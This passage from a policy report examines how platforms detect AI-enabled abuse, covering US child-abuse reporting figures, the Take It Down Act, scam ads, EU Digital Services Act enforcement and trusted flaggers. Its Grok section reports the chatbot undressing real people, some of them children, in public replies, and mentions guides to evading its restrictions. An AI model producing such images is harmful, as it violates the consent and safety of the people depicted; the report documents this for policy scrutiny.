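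Researchers with this access might discover that a network's recommendations spread sexual deepfakes, or that scammers reuse the same wording across thousands of accounts. This kind of detection could reveal abuse that the company had missed or preferred not to count. However, researchers must first apply for access and later publish their findings, a process far too slow to stop one person's attack. Access to ordinary ChatGPT conversations would also depend on whether the designation covers more than search, which is unresolved.

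An accredited body could review possible misuse as it happened if the developer sent it suspicious conversations immediately. Facebook has used a similar arrangement for misinformation, giving independent fact-checkers a feed of posts selected by its own systems. For a chatbot, reviewers with no stake in the company could decide whether a user was writing a crime novel or planning a crime, and whether to call the police. However, another organisation would be reading private conversations, and the developer's software would still have to find the suspicious ones first.

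## Do companies look for abuse when the law does not make them?

Cox and Wyden expected companies to search for bad material voluntarily once the law protected them for doing so. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the best test of that expectation because American law makes companies report the CSAM they know of but doesn't make them search for it, and all the reports go to one place.

### The duty to report

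Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, a section of the federal criminal code, a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must promptly report it to the CyberTipline, which is run by the non-profit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC then passes the report to police, often in another country. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, which means contacting a child for sexual purposes. For providers with at least 100 million monthly users, it also raised the maximum fine for a first knowing and wilful failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000.

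Under subsection (f), nothing in the section requires a provider to monitor its users, watch their communications or search for abuse. Every file a company finds creates a legal duty to report it, so a company can avoid that duty and the risk of fines by never looking. If this statute were their only incentive, companies would look as little as possible.

Many companies look for abuse even when the law does not require it. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year, all but about 170,000 of them from companies, and users' complaints alone could hardly account for that many. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports, but just over 300 sent any in 2025, and five sent more than 75% of the total. Meta sent nearly 11 million, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*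 (2026).

Only 78 companies used NCMEC's list of 12.1 million digital fingerprints of known abuse files. Some others have their own tools, and nobody knows how many companies search in total. A company that sends no reports may have no CSAM on its service or may never have checked, and the law doesn't require it to say which.

### What police can use

NCMEC classed 18.8 million of the 2025 reports as "referrals", which usually include user details, the imagery and a possible location. It classed 4.5 million as "informational", meaning they contain too little information or concern an image that many people have already reported. The two figures add up to more than the total, so any percentage calculated from them would be unreliable.

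Feedback from police is less favorable. They closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because they had too little information to open an investigation, according to The Washington Times (2026). Police were unable to act on more than 80% of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on, though officers may be more likely to comment on a bad report than a good one. At the dating app Grindr, the share of reports with any location information fell from 35% in 2024 to 4% in 2025.

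The statute lets companies decide most of what a report contains, so a report can comply without giving a name or location. Companies also have an incentive to over-report, because they can be fined for failing to report but not for sending investigators useless reports. TikTok routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation, and when NCMEC raised this, the company reportedly answered that it had higher priorities.

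Public pressure can evidently achieve some of what a legal duty would. Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry into eight companies in April 2026. By August NCMEC was crediting all eight with significantly better reports, according to the committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Grindr had resubmitted about 7,000 reports with location data and promised another 54,000, and Elon Musk's xAI had begun to include the prompts that users typed to make images. But the committee was publicising its own chairman's success, and most of the changes concerned the quality of reports, not how hard the companies searched for abuse.

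Regulators can also push companies to search. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled with Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, over "doing little to block" CSAM. In Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025), the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn warns that such pressure could free offenders, because courts may treat a search the government compels as the government's own.

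### Three changes in the law and technology

The REPORT Act shows that a duty to report can increase reports even without a duty to search. Companies sent 5,976 reports of child sex trafficking in the first half of 2024 and 62,891 in the first half of 2025, according to HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI*. Trafficking is unlikely to have increased tenfold in a year. NCMEC thinks the new figures are closer to the truth, which would mean that many companies had been coming across such cases and not reporting them. However, Senator Blackburn's office complained of a "sharp decline" in total reports from Google, Discord, Microsoft and X after the Act passed.

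In late 2023, Meta began to make end-to-end encryption the default for private messages on Facebook. Only the sender and the recipient can read these messages, so Meta can't scan them. Companies reported 19% fewer incidents in 2024, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children named Meta's encryption as the main cause, according to NBC News' *Child exploitation watchdog says Meta encryption led to sharp decrease in tips* (2025).

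Encryption can't explain the whole fall in the count. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* mentions that NCMEC had also started to let companies "bundle" related incidents into a single report, which lowers the number of reports even if companies find just as much abuse. The NZ Herald also cites a 20% drop at X, Google, Discord and Microsoft, which Meta's encryption could not have caused. Still, Meta supplies about half of the world's largest collection of abuse reports, and it was free to stop scanning much of what it used to scan. Encryption also protects the private messages of many innocent people, so Meta's decision does not simply show a loss of interest in finding abuse.

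The third example, from Europe, shows that voluntary searching depends on the law permitting it. In December 2020, EU privacy law began to cover messaging services, and companies could no longer legally scan messages for CSAM. Reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% before lawmakers passed a temporary exemption, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026.

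### AI-related reports

NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is easy to misread as a huge rise in AI-made abuse images. Many people misread an earlier count, for the first half of 2025, in that way for about six months.

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. About 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the reporting form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", which companies used for very different things. Amazon had been scanning material from the public web before training its models on it, and ticked the box whenever its software found a possible match with known CSAM. None of Amazon's reports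 concerned AI-generated images. Bloomberg journalists established this in January 2026.

Few of the flagged files turned out to be CSAM. Amazon had sent 1,098,047 such reports by the end of 2025, but when its staff reviewed them, they confirmed only 4,376. The company retracted the other 99.6%, about 250 false alarms for each real file. It had deliberately set its software to flag too much. That makes sense for cleaning training data, where wrongly deleting a photo does almost no harm, but not for sending tips to the police. The reports were not useful, but the scanning may well have been, because Amazon removed the flagged files before training.

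NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 2025 reports as follows.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Training data at other companies | Over 12,000 |
| Users who put an abuse file into an AI tool or altered one, with no text prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and typed a prompt to try to make CSAM | Over 30,000 |
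| Users who made or possessed AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chats | Over 3,000 |
| Unclear | Over 133,000 |

Amazon's AI division sent 30,759 reports in 2024, so it accounts for roughly three quarters of the rise in reports. About 185,000 reports, an eighth of the 2025 total, clearly concerned what users did, and some of the unclear ones probably did too.

Even without Amazon's scans, the categories add up to about 330,000 reports, roughly five times the whole 2024 figure. (EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) gives a higher number, which probably comes from subtracting 1.1 million from the rounded total.) The largest group of user reports concerns people who fed existing abuse files into an AI tool. A company can often catch those files with the fingerprints it already uses to check uploads, but a newly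 generated image has no fingerprint on any list.

Companies are also bad at labelling AI-made images. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 of the files they received as AI-generated, while the companies that sent the files had labelled just over 11,000.

The number of reports is a poor measure of how much abuse companies find. It can rise because a company lowers its threshold for reporting or a legislature adds a crime to the list that companies must report, and it can fall because companies bundle reports. Duplicates also inflate it. Only 48% of the images that companies sent in 2025 were unique, and one child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Most importantly, the number doesn't measure how much abuse companies missed. xAI sent over 135,000 reports in 2025 and another 127,000 by June 2026, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's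 *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*. The faster pace could mean that more people were abusing Grok, that xAI had started to look harder after the scandal, or both.

A count from outside the companies suggests that the increase is real. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline, identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The hotline's figures also depend on how much its analysts search, but a change in Amazon's software wouldn't affect them.

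The best measure would be what happened after a report, such as an arrest or a child whom police found and protected. Techdirt offers some evidence of this kind, noting that police have arrested several people for making CSAM with Grok, in some cases because X had reported them to NCMEC.

### Intimate images and the Take It Down Act

The classmate in the hypothetical case is an adult, so the social network has no duty to report the nude image to NCMEC. Until May 2026, no federal law required the network to remove the image either.

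In a 2024 experiment, researchers at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-made nude images of invented women on X, then reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, and none of the other 25 in more than three weeks. Section 230 does not shield platforms from copyright claims, and a platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can face a lawsuit. The experiment covered only one platform, but it cleanly compares how the same company handled the same kind of image with and without a legal threat.

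The law has treated intimate images similarly since 19 May 2026, when the Take It Down Act's removal rule took effect. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies it knows of, but it doesn't have to search for a second nude that the student makes from the same photo.

A week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the law. He suggested that platforms share fingerprints of removed images with NCMEC or, for images of adults, with the charity StopNCII.org, according to The Record. Sharing them would help stop copies on other services, but the Act doesn't require it.

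On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to 12 nudification sites and mentioned penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. It accused them of having no procedure for victims to request removal of images on the sites, not of undressing strangers. In principle, a site could fix this apparent violation by adding a form and answering requests on time, and keep selling nudes. The FTC's approach also depends on images appearing on the site itself, so an app that only returns a picture to its user would be harder to pursue this way.

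In September, the FTC was still asking victims to report uncooperative platforms (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026), and it scheduled an educational event for librarians in December. It had apparently not sued anyone under the Act by early December. The Justice Department has been more forceful with publishers of such images. In June it seized websites that carried deepfake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

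It is unclear whether platforms now remove images faster, because there seem to be no public figures on how many requests they receive or how many they meet within 48 hours. The Act doesn't require them to publish any. NCMEC's figures for children's images give a rough baseline. It sent companies more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, and they took an average of 2.6 days to remove an image, a little over the new limit. If platforms published the same figure for images of adults, researchers could at least see whether the deadline had sped up removals.

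Wrongful removals are just as hard to count. The Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, and it gives the person who posted the image no formal way to object. Copyright law has such a procedure, but its takedown notices still cause problems. In a lawsuit by the local news group Channel 781, a federal court in Massachusetts ruled that copyright owners may send notices based on an unreasonable belief if they sincerely hold it (Gedlu, 2026, *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case*). Still, platforms that face liability don't delete everything people complain about. Reddit removed 55% of the items that copyright owners reported in the first half of 2026 (Van der Sar, 2026, *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*). Platforms may well be less sceptical of reports under the new Act, because a nude image takes less legal analysis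 than a copyright claim and 48 hours leaves little time to question a report.

### Fraud

Fraud has no equivalent of the CyberTipline or the Take It Down Act. The FTC reports that Americans lost over $2 billion to social media scams in 2025, but it doesn't say how much of this involved AI.

Platforms do look for scams, but they also earn money from scammers who buy ads. Reuters reported in November 2025 that, according to internal documents, Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. The documents also showed that Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged suspicious advertisers more if the estimate was lower. Meta called the revenue projection rough and too inclusive. Even half that share would give the company a strong financial reason to accept more fraud than its users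 would.

In September 2026 the FTC asked for public comment on whether to make a rule against ad-optimisation practices that may help people who impersonate businesses or government agencies, Newsroom America reports.

### How much Section 230 explains

It is hard to prove that Section 230 caused either the gaps or the 21 million reports. The immunity has covered the whole country since 1996, so there is no state without it to use as a comparison. The duty to report CSAM is also part of federal criminal law, which Section 230 doesn't affect.

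Comparisons within one company are more informative. Meta had the same immunity when it sent nearly 11 million reports of child exploitation and when it kept advertisers it suspected of fraud, so something else must explain the difference, most likely money and reputation. Hardly anyone defends a company that tolerates CSAM, and CSAM brings in no advertising revenue. On this evidence, Cox and Wyden were right that protected companies would search for abuse, but only for some kinds.

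The Take It Down Act doesn't show what companies would do without the immunity, because Congress added a removal duty and left Section 230 in place. The Bouck ruling is closer to a real test because it gave companies a reason to review fewer ads. If other courts follow it, a drop in reviews would be good evidence for Cox and Wyden's original fear. Outsiders could see the drop only if companies published how many ads they check.

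## Have the Digital Services Act's duties made platforms find more abuse?

The DSA makes platforms publish a great deal of data, but the published figures can't show whether the Act's duties have made platforms find more abuse. Since September 2023, the largest platforms have had to send the European Commission an entry for most posts they remove, hide or demote in the EU. The Commission collects these entries in the public DSA Transparency Database. Each entry gives the platform's reason for acting and shows whether software made the decision and whether the platform found the post itself or acted on a notice.

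### What the database can measure

The share of removals that platforms initiate is an incomplete measure of detection because it leaves out every post that nobody found. That share is very high, since most entries come from the platforms' own searches. Suppose the social network in the classmate's case removes 900 sexual deepfakes on its own and 100 after reports, while another 4,000 stay up unnoticed. It initiated 90% of its removals but found only 18% of the deepfakes itself. If it then makes its reporting form so hard to use that it receives only half as many reports, the share it initiated rises to about 95%, even though it removes fewer deepfakes.

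Automation rates have a similar weakness. A high rate means that software made most of the decisions, but the software could still be missing nearly all the abuse. The DSA also requires platforms to publish estimates of their software's accuracy, but these mostly cover the posts it flagged.

*The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), by Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, examined all 353 million entries that the eight largest social networks submitted in the first 100 days and compared them with the companies' own transparency reports. It found that a considerable part of the data was inconsistent, and that X's was the worst. Platforms also don't have to file entries for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so many scam posts may never appear. Because the database began at about the same time as the duties, it has no earlier figures to compare with.

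### What happens when a user reports a post

HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, reported 301 posts to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X between April 2024 and July 2025 for its paper *Rights without reach*. The posts included incitement to hatred, banned symbols, defamation and insults. Lawyers checked each post before it was reported and kept only those that were very likely illegal. HateAid did not become a trusted flagger until June 2025, so most of its reports presumably were not given priority.

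Platforms removed 44% of the posts after a first report in 2024 and 47% in 2025. After HateAid filed 134 internal complaints and took 50 cases to outside dispute bodies, the final removal rate was still only 57%. Removal rates differed a lot between platforms.

| Platform | Removed after a report or complaint, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 78% | 44% |
| Instagram | 52% | 40% |
| TikTok | 33% | 46% |
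| YouTube | 38% | 28% |
| X | 74% over both years | |

HateAid warns that the results are not representative. If the posts were spread evenly, each platform received about 30 a year, so TikTok's improvement could easily be chance. Facebook's fall is harder to dismiss as chance because it followed Meta's decision in January 2025 to relax its own rules on some political and religious content. That change should not have affected the removal of illegal posts, but HateAid found posts still online in 2025 that were comparable to ones Meta had removed the year before.

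The study measures how platforms respond to reports and provides little evidence of how much abuse they find on their own. It does show that some platforms discourage reports. On Facebook, reporting a threat as illegal took at least 15 clicks, compared with five to report it as a breach of the company's rules. In a separate test that HateAid cites, users gave up on 27% of the reports they began through the channels for illegal content. In 2024, TikTok made no decision within three months on 71% of clearly illegal posts in "algospeak", which uses emojis or unusual characters to get past filters.

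On 30 November 2026, the European Commission announced that Meta's promises to make reporting and complaints easier on Facebook and Instagram had become legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to carry them out. If more users then report illegal posts, total removals may rise while the share that Meta initiates falls.

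### What the Commission has fined

The European Commission keeps a list of its actions under the DSA. As of 24 July 2026 it showed three fines.

| Company | Fine | Date | Time since proceedings opened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | €120 million | 5 December 2025 | Almost 24 months | Misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and too little data for researchers |
| Temu | €200 million | 28 May 2026 | 19 months | An inadequate assessment of the risk of illegal products |
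| AliExpress | €550 million | 20 July 2026 | 28 months | Failure to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products |

The fine on X matters for detection because outsiders need advertising records and research data to check what a platform misses. It did not concern finding or removing illegal posts. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems.

Temu, an online marketplace, was penalised for not studying the risks on its service, which is closer to a penalty for poor detection. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, writes that Temu's risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping and did not examine its own service, including whether its recommendations promoted illegal goods. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, issued in November, concerns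 a separate issue, Temu's failure to reduce the risk.

The AliExpress decision is the first to punish a failure to find and remove illegal material. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) cites both poor assessment and a lack of effective measures. Stan's *AliExpress fine* (2026) reports that AliExpress had not checked whether it had enough staff to review suspicious listings and judged its moderation by a single flattering metric. It also reports that counterfeit clothes, unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics stayed online for weeks even after someone had flagged them, and that the site's software recommended illegal products to shoppers. A Spanish summary of the decision, *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, adds that the company overestimated how well its system for detecting and removing illegal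 products worked.

*EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026) reports that AliExpress called the fine disproportionate, and DW reports that the company plans to appeal. The decision punishes a weak system, so even if it survives, a platform doesn't break Article 35 by missing one toy or one nude image. Unsafe products are also easier to identify than most AI-enabled abuse, because an inspector can buy a toy and test it but can't tell from a picture whether the person shown consented.

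In the first large case about AI-enabled abuse in advertising, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads. According to the preliminary findings, millions of these ads appeared billions of times in the EU, and the risk barely changed over Meta's first four yearly assessments. The Commission also faulted Meta for not properly assessing well-known tactics, including AI-made videos and images of public figures appearing to recommend investments, and for not doing enough to detect the fake accounts behind large numbers of scam ads.

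These findings are provisional, and Meta can still reply. But the European Commission lists "effective proactive and reactive measures to detect and act on scam ads" among the ways Meta could comply, along with checking advertisers' identities and exchanging warnings with banks. Because these are officially only examples, they don't breach the ban on general monitoring, but Meta will probably treat proactive detection as compulsory. The case also concerns the abuse that platforms have the most financial reason to tolerate, judging by Meta's internal revenue projections.

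### Grok

X removed more of the posts HateAid reported than any other platform and answered 70% of the reports in under an hour. The best-known case of AI-enabled abuse so far happened on X a few months after the study ended.

From late December 2025, Grok edited photos to undress the people in them for any X user who asked in a public reply. Some of the people undressed were children. Victims did not have to use Grok to be targeted, and often learned of the edited picture only from the replies.

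The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. CCDH used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period, then scaled up the results. The estimate of 23,000 is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

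The definition of "sexualised" matters more than the sampling error. CCDH counted people in swimwear or underwear as well as explicit scenes, and it did not examine the prompts or the original photos, so some of the 3 million images may show invented people or adults who had asked for the picture. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, refers to at least 23,000 CSAM images, but that figure is an estimate rather than a minimum, and some of the images CCDH counted may not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

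X's duty to assess risks should have applied before this happened. Vergnolle found that none of the three yearly risk reports X had published under the DSA mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In one report, X called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" and still classed its spread on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that each of the three versions of Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. Lawyers also argue about how much of ChatGPT the DSA covers, but X's position is weaker because Grok posted directly on the social network.

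On 9 January, X limited image requests to paying subscribers. A few days later it announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothes, including for subscribers. But Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and of one elected American official, on Grok's own website. Guides to getting around the restrictions were publicly available. In a filing for its stock market launch, SpaceX, which by then owned X and xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

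### The investigations into Grok

The European Commission opened a DSA investigation into Grok and X's recommendation system on 26 January 2026. One issue is whether X assessed the risks before it introduced the image features. The Commission had listed no findings by late July, and Vergnolle still described the outcome as open in December. Ireland's data protection authority is separately investigating whether X had a legal basis for processing the photos and had built in proper safeguards, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. This investigation may matter as much as the Commission's, since the Russmedia ruling has made data protection law a powerful tool against platforms.

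In the United Kingdom, Ofcom opened its Grok investigation under the Online Safety Act in January and had apparently not reached a decision by early December. The data protection regulator opened its own investigation in February. In October, Ofcom warned X about illegal hate and terrorist content, a separate problem. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Ofcom remained concerned even though X was responding faster.

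The United States has no comparable duty for a regulator to enforce. California's attorney general began an investigation in January, and the victims' lawsuits against xAI are still mostly about procedure. No authority in the three jurisdictions seems to have fined X or xAI over the images.

### Whether single ownership helped

X and xAI belonged to the same corporate group, so the group had all the information, from the original photo to the number of views. If missing information were the main obstacle to detection, the group should have noticed the abuse within hours.

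It very likely did notice, since the images were public and journalists were writing about them. But it took about eleven days to introduce the first restriction, so knowing about the abuse was evidently not enough to make it act quickly. Staffing may explain part of the delay. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, for a service with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Commercial motives may explain more, as xAI had advertised a "spicy" mode for its image and video tool.

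One advantage of single ownership was that, once the group decided to act, it could change the model and the social network together without notifying another company and waiting for an answer. A separate platform could only have deleted Grok's pictures one by one or blocked the chatbot.

The scandal was also visible to outsiders because Grok posted the images in public replies on X, which allowed CCDH to take its sample. Nobody could have made the same estimate for a nudification app that returns each picture privately, or even for requests typed into Grok's own app. This is only one case, and X's owner is unusually hostile to moderation, so another corporate group with the same information might well use it better. But the case is a good reason to doubt that a law requiring companies to share data would, by itself, lead them to detect much more abuse.

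### Abuse on small sites

Much of the abuse happens on sites to which the DSA's heaviest duties do not apply. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or similar material. They linked 50 members to such sites, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

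The headline figure includes more than live manipulated images. The sites hosted such images of eight members, all women. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool next to a politician's portrait or biography. Many of the remaining results were old search entries whose images may have disappeared or never existed. If only live images are counted, about one woman in 35 was affected. The gateway pages are arguably more worrying because they direct visitors to tools for making new images.

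Shultz and colleagues blame three features of EU law: it acts after the harm, relies on victims to find and report the images, and puts its strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of this material is on small sites, often abroad. Better enforcement against X or Meta wouldn't address the material on those small sites. They want search engines to remove all results from sites that the authorities have seized, and they want hosts, payment companies and app stores to have duties of care. Google and Bing already have the DSA's strongest duties, so the Commission might be able to achieve part of the search proposal without a new law.

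### Whether it is too early to judge

Defenders of the DSA can fairly answer that most of its enforcement is less than a year old. The law has applied to all platforms only since February 2024, and national regulators had to hire staff before they could enforce it. According to heise's *DSA Report*, the German regulator had opened four proceedings by the end of 2024 and opened 26 more in 2025, many of them about how companies handle notices. The AliExpress fine covers conduct up to about June 2025, so any improvement it causes would not yet appear in studies like HateAid's.

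The law's newness explains only some of the delays. HateAid cites press reports that the Commission held back its fine on X while the EU negotiated with the United States over tariffs, and Vergnolle describes continuing American pressure to enforce the law less. If the Grok investigation takes as long as the three cases that ended in fines, the decision will come between August 2027 and May 2028.

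The Commission can act much faster. In April 2024 it threatened emergency measures against TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and TikTok suspended the rewards within two days. The list of actions to July 2026 includes no comparable step over Grok.

TikTok Lite also illustrates a second defence, that successful prevention does not show up in the data. In that case, the company withdrew a feature rather than removing posts. If Meta began verifying its advertisers' identities and scammers went elsewhere, its removals would fall, and a careless reader of the Transparency Database might conclude that Meta had stopped looking for scams.

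This is a sound objection to judging the DSA by removals, but it also means supporters can't use the same figures to claim success. A better test would be to have independent reviewers label a random sample of posts or ads every year, to estimate how much illegal material is still online. CCDH did something close to this with 20,000 images. The DSA's auditors and vetted researchers could do it with better data, though they would need larger or more targeted samples for rare abuse.

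The Commission has started to ask for figures of this kind. In October, after fining Temu, it accepted a plan from the company that includes "reliable metrics" for whether Temu's measures reduce the spread of illegal content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment, so the first results should reach the Commission by late February 2027.

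## Do trusted flaggers find and remove what platforms miss?

Platforms remove a lot of illegal material after trusted flaggers report it. Meta almost always agrees to remove the scam ads that one Lithuanian flagger reports, though more than a third of the intimate images that a French hotline deals with stay online. The flaggers' published results don't show how much of the removed material would have stayed online without their reports.

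Some EU countries have many more flaggers than others. At the end of March 2026 the European Commission's list had 71 entries from 21 countries, including ten from Italy, eight each from Austria and France, and four from Germany. Many flaggers cover several subjects. Scams, illegal speech and "cyber violence" (such as harassment) each appear in 25 entries, and intellectual property and the protection of minors in 23 each. Only eight entries mention cyber violence against women, and none of the subjects is specific to AI.

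By November there were 90 flaggers, but five of the 27 member states still had none. Ireland, which at first had only its central bank, has added the Irish Internet Hotline, a music rights organisation and a Jewish community council, according to Telecompaper's *Irish regulator awards Trusted Flagger status to three groups*.

Platforms must publish how many notices they receive from trusted flaggers, but there seems to be no EU-wide total. e-Enfance, the charity that runs the French helpline 3018 for young people, describes itself as the flagger that sends the most notices to social media platforms in Europe. Its *Transparency Report 2025* lists 1,946 notices to online platforms that year. About 60 bodies had trusted flagger status by the end of 2025, so if e-Enfance is right, together they sent social networks at most about 117,000 notices that year, and probably far fewer. By comparison,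 the eight largest networks logged 353 million moderation decisions in the first 100 days of the DSA's public database.

Trusted flaggers start only a tiny share of all moderation, though a single notice can cover many posts. They could matter more on small services that receive few notices. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, lists just 120 notices of illegal content for the second half of 2025.

### Results for 2025

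The flaggers' yearly reports are hard to compare because the flaggers count different things. Point de Contact, a French hotline for illegal content, counts the reports it receives (summarised in INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report*, 2026). Hungary's media authority, NMHH, does the same for its own hotline (*Internet Hotline Annual Report 2025*). e-Enfance counts the notices it sends. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group that investigates scams and disinformation, counts its reports to Meta, most of which covered many Facebook pages (*2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work*).

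| Flagger | Volume in 2025 | Share removed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point de Contact (France) | 122,317 reports received, 45,086 items judged illegal | 97% overall, 64% for non-consensual intimate images | — |
| e-Enfance (France) | 1,946 notices sent to platforms | 0% to 83%, depending on the platform | A few hours to several weeks |
| Debunk.org (Lithuania) | 1,468 reports sent to Meta, April to December | 99.8% | 75 hours on average |
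| Internet Hotline (Hungary) | 2,575 reports received | — | — |

Point de Contact's 97% mostly reflects child sexual abuse material. Its separate annual report, which Better Internet for Kids summarises, has slightly different totals (122,169 reports and 45,825 illegal items) and identifies 35,217 web pages of such material, more than three quarters of the illegal items. Non-consensual intimate images (NCII) can only be a small part of the rest. Even if companies had removed every other item, the share x of intimate images would have to satisfy

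0.64x + (1 − x) = 0.97

which gives an x of about 8%. The classmate in the hypothetical case should therefore expect something closer to 64%, even with a specialist's help. The difficulty of judging consent from an image probably explains much of the gap.

Debunk.org's 99.8% has a different explanation. The group searches Meta's public library of ads, connects pages that promote the same fraudulent websites, and sends Meta archived evidence. In nine months its reports led Meta to remove 26,255 Facebook pages and about 5.9 million ads. This is good evidence that a small outside body can find abuse that a platform with far more data has missed or tolerated. Judging by the internal documents that Reuters described, Meta may already have suspected some of these advertisers.

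However, the 99.8% rate measures reports, not ads. In one campaign, scammers posed as Interpol, Europol and other authorities and offered refunds to fraud victims. Debunk.org counted more than 1,100 pages and 50,000 ads, and its 105 reports led Meta to remove 874 pages and 29,156 ads. The rest may have disappeared on their own or fallen outside the reports, but the reports clearly didn't lead Meta to remove 99.8% of the campaign.

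Meta's speed is a bigger problem. Ads in the refund campaign often ran for only 6 to 15 hours, while Meta took an average of 75 hours to decide on a report, and 333 hours in the slowest week. Many of the ads had presumably ended before Meta acted. Removing the pages could still stop the scammers from using them for new ads.

German consumer advocates had less success. heise online reports that the consumer federation vzbv sent AliExpress three notices as a trusted flagger in 2025 and that none led to a deletion, although one concerned a toy that is illegal to sell anywhere in the EU. Facebook took seven days to react to a fake animal sanctuary selling goods for €25 that cost €3 on Temu. The federation has complained to the German regulator about Google and started passing some cases to its own lawyers.

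### Six levels of compliance

e-Enfance found that platforms' reporting channels fall into six levels:

1. A dedicated portal that identifies trusted flaggers and lets them track notices and appeal (Meta, TikTok, Discord and eBay).
2. A dedicated form or email address with no tracking (Snapchat, Google, Telegram and WhatsApp).
3. A general contact point that flaggers also have to use, with no guarantee of priority (Shein).
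4. A general form or email address that mentions trusted flaggers and promises priority, but has no tracking (X, Pinterest, Roblox and Reddit).
5. A general form or email address that doesn't mention them, so staff may treat their notices like anyone else's (Temu, Twitch, Yubo and others).
6. No working channel at all (Doxbin and several other small sites).

Levels 5 and 6 may breach the DSA, because a platform can hardly prioritise notices it doesn't recognise or can't receive. But e-Enfance's results for individual services show that a good channel doesn't guarantee removal.

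| Service | Level | Notices | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 1 | 1,021 | 83% |
| Instagram | 1 | 326 | 56% |
| Discord | 1 | 44 | 45% |
| Snapchat | 2 | 227 | 43% |
| YouTube | 2 | 52 | 35% |
| Telegram | 2 | 36 | 81% |
| X | 4 | 65 | 23% |
| Roblox | 4 | 7 | 0% |

Facebook has the same kind of portal as Instagram, but its removal rate was only 30%. X answered every notice but left more than three quarters of the material online, so a high response rate doesn't necessarily mean a high removal rate. e-Enfance reports a 70% removal rate for Google's Blogger, but its own counts, 34 out of 63, give 54%.

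Even when a platform acts on a report, the content may still be online. Some platforms block a post only in France, so a victim's relatives or classmates abroad can still see it. Snapchat, Roblox and Yubo sometimes replied that they had taken appropriate measures without saying what they were, so the helpline couldn't tell the victim whether the image was gone.

### What accreditation adds

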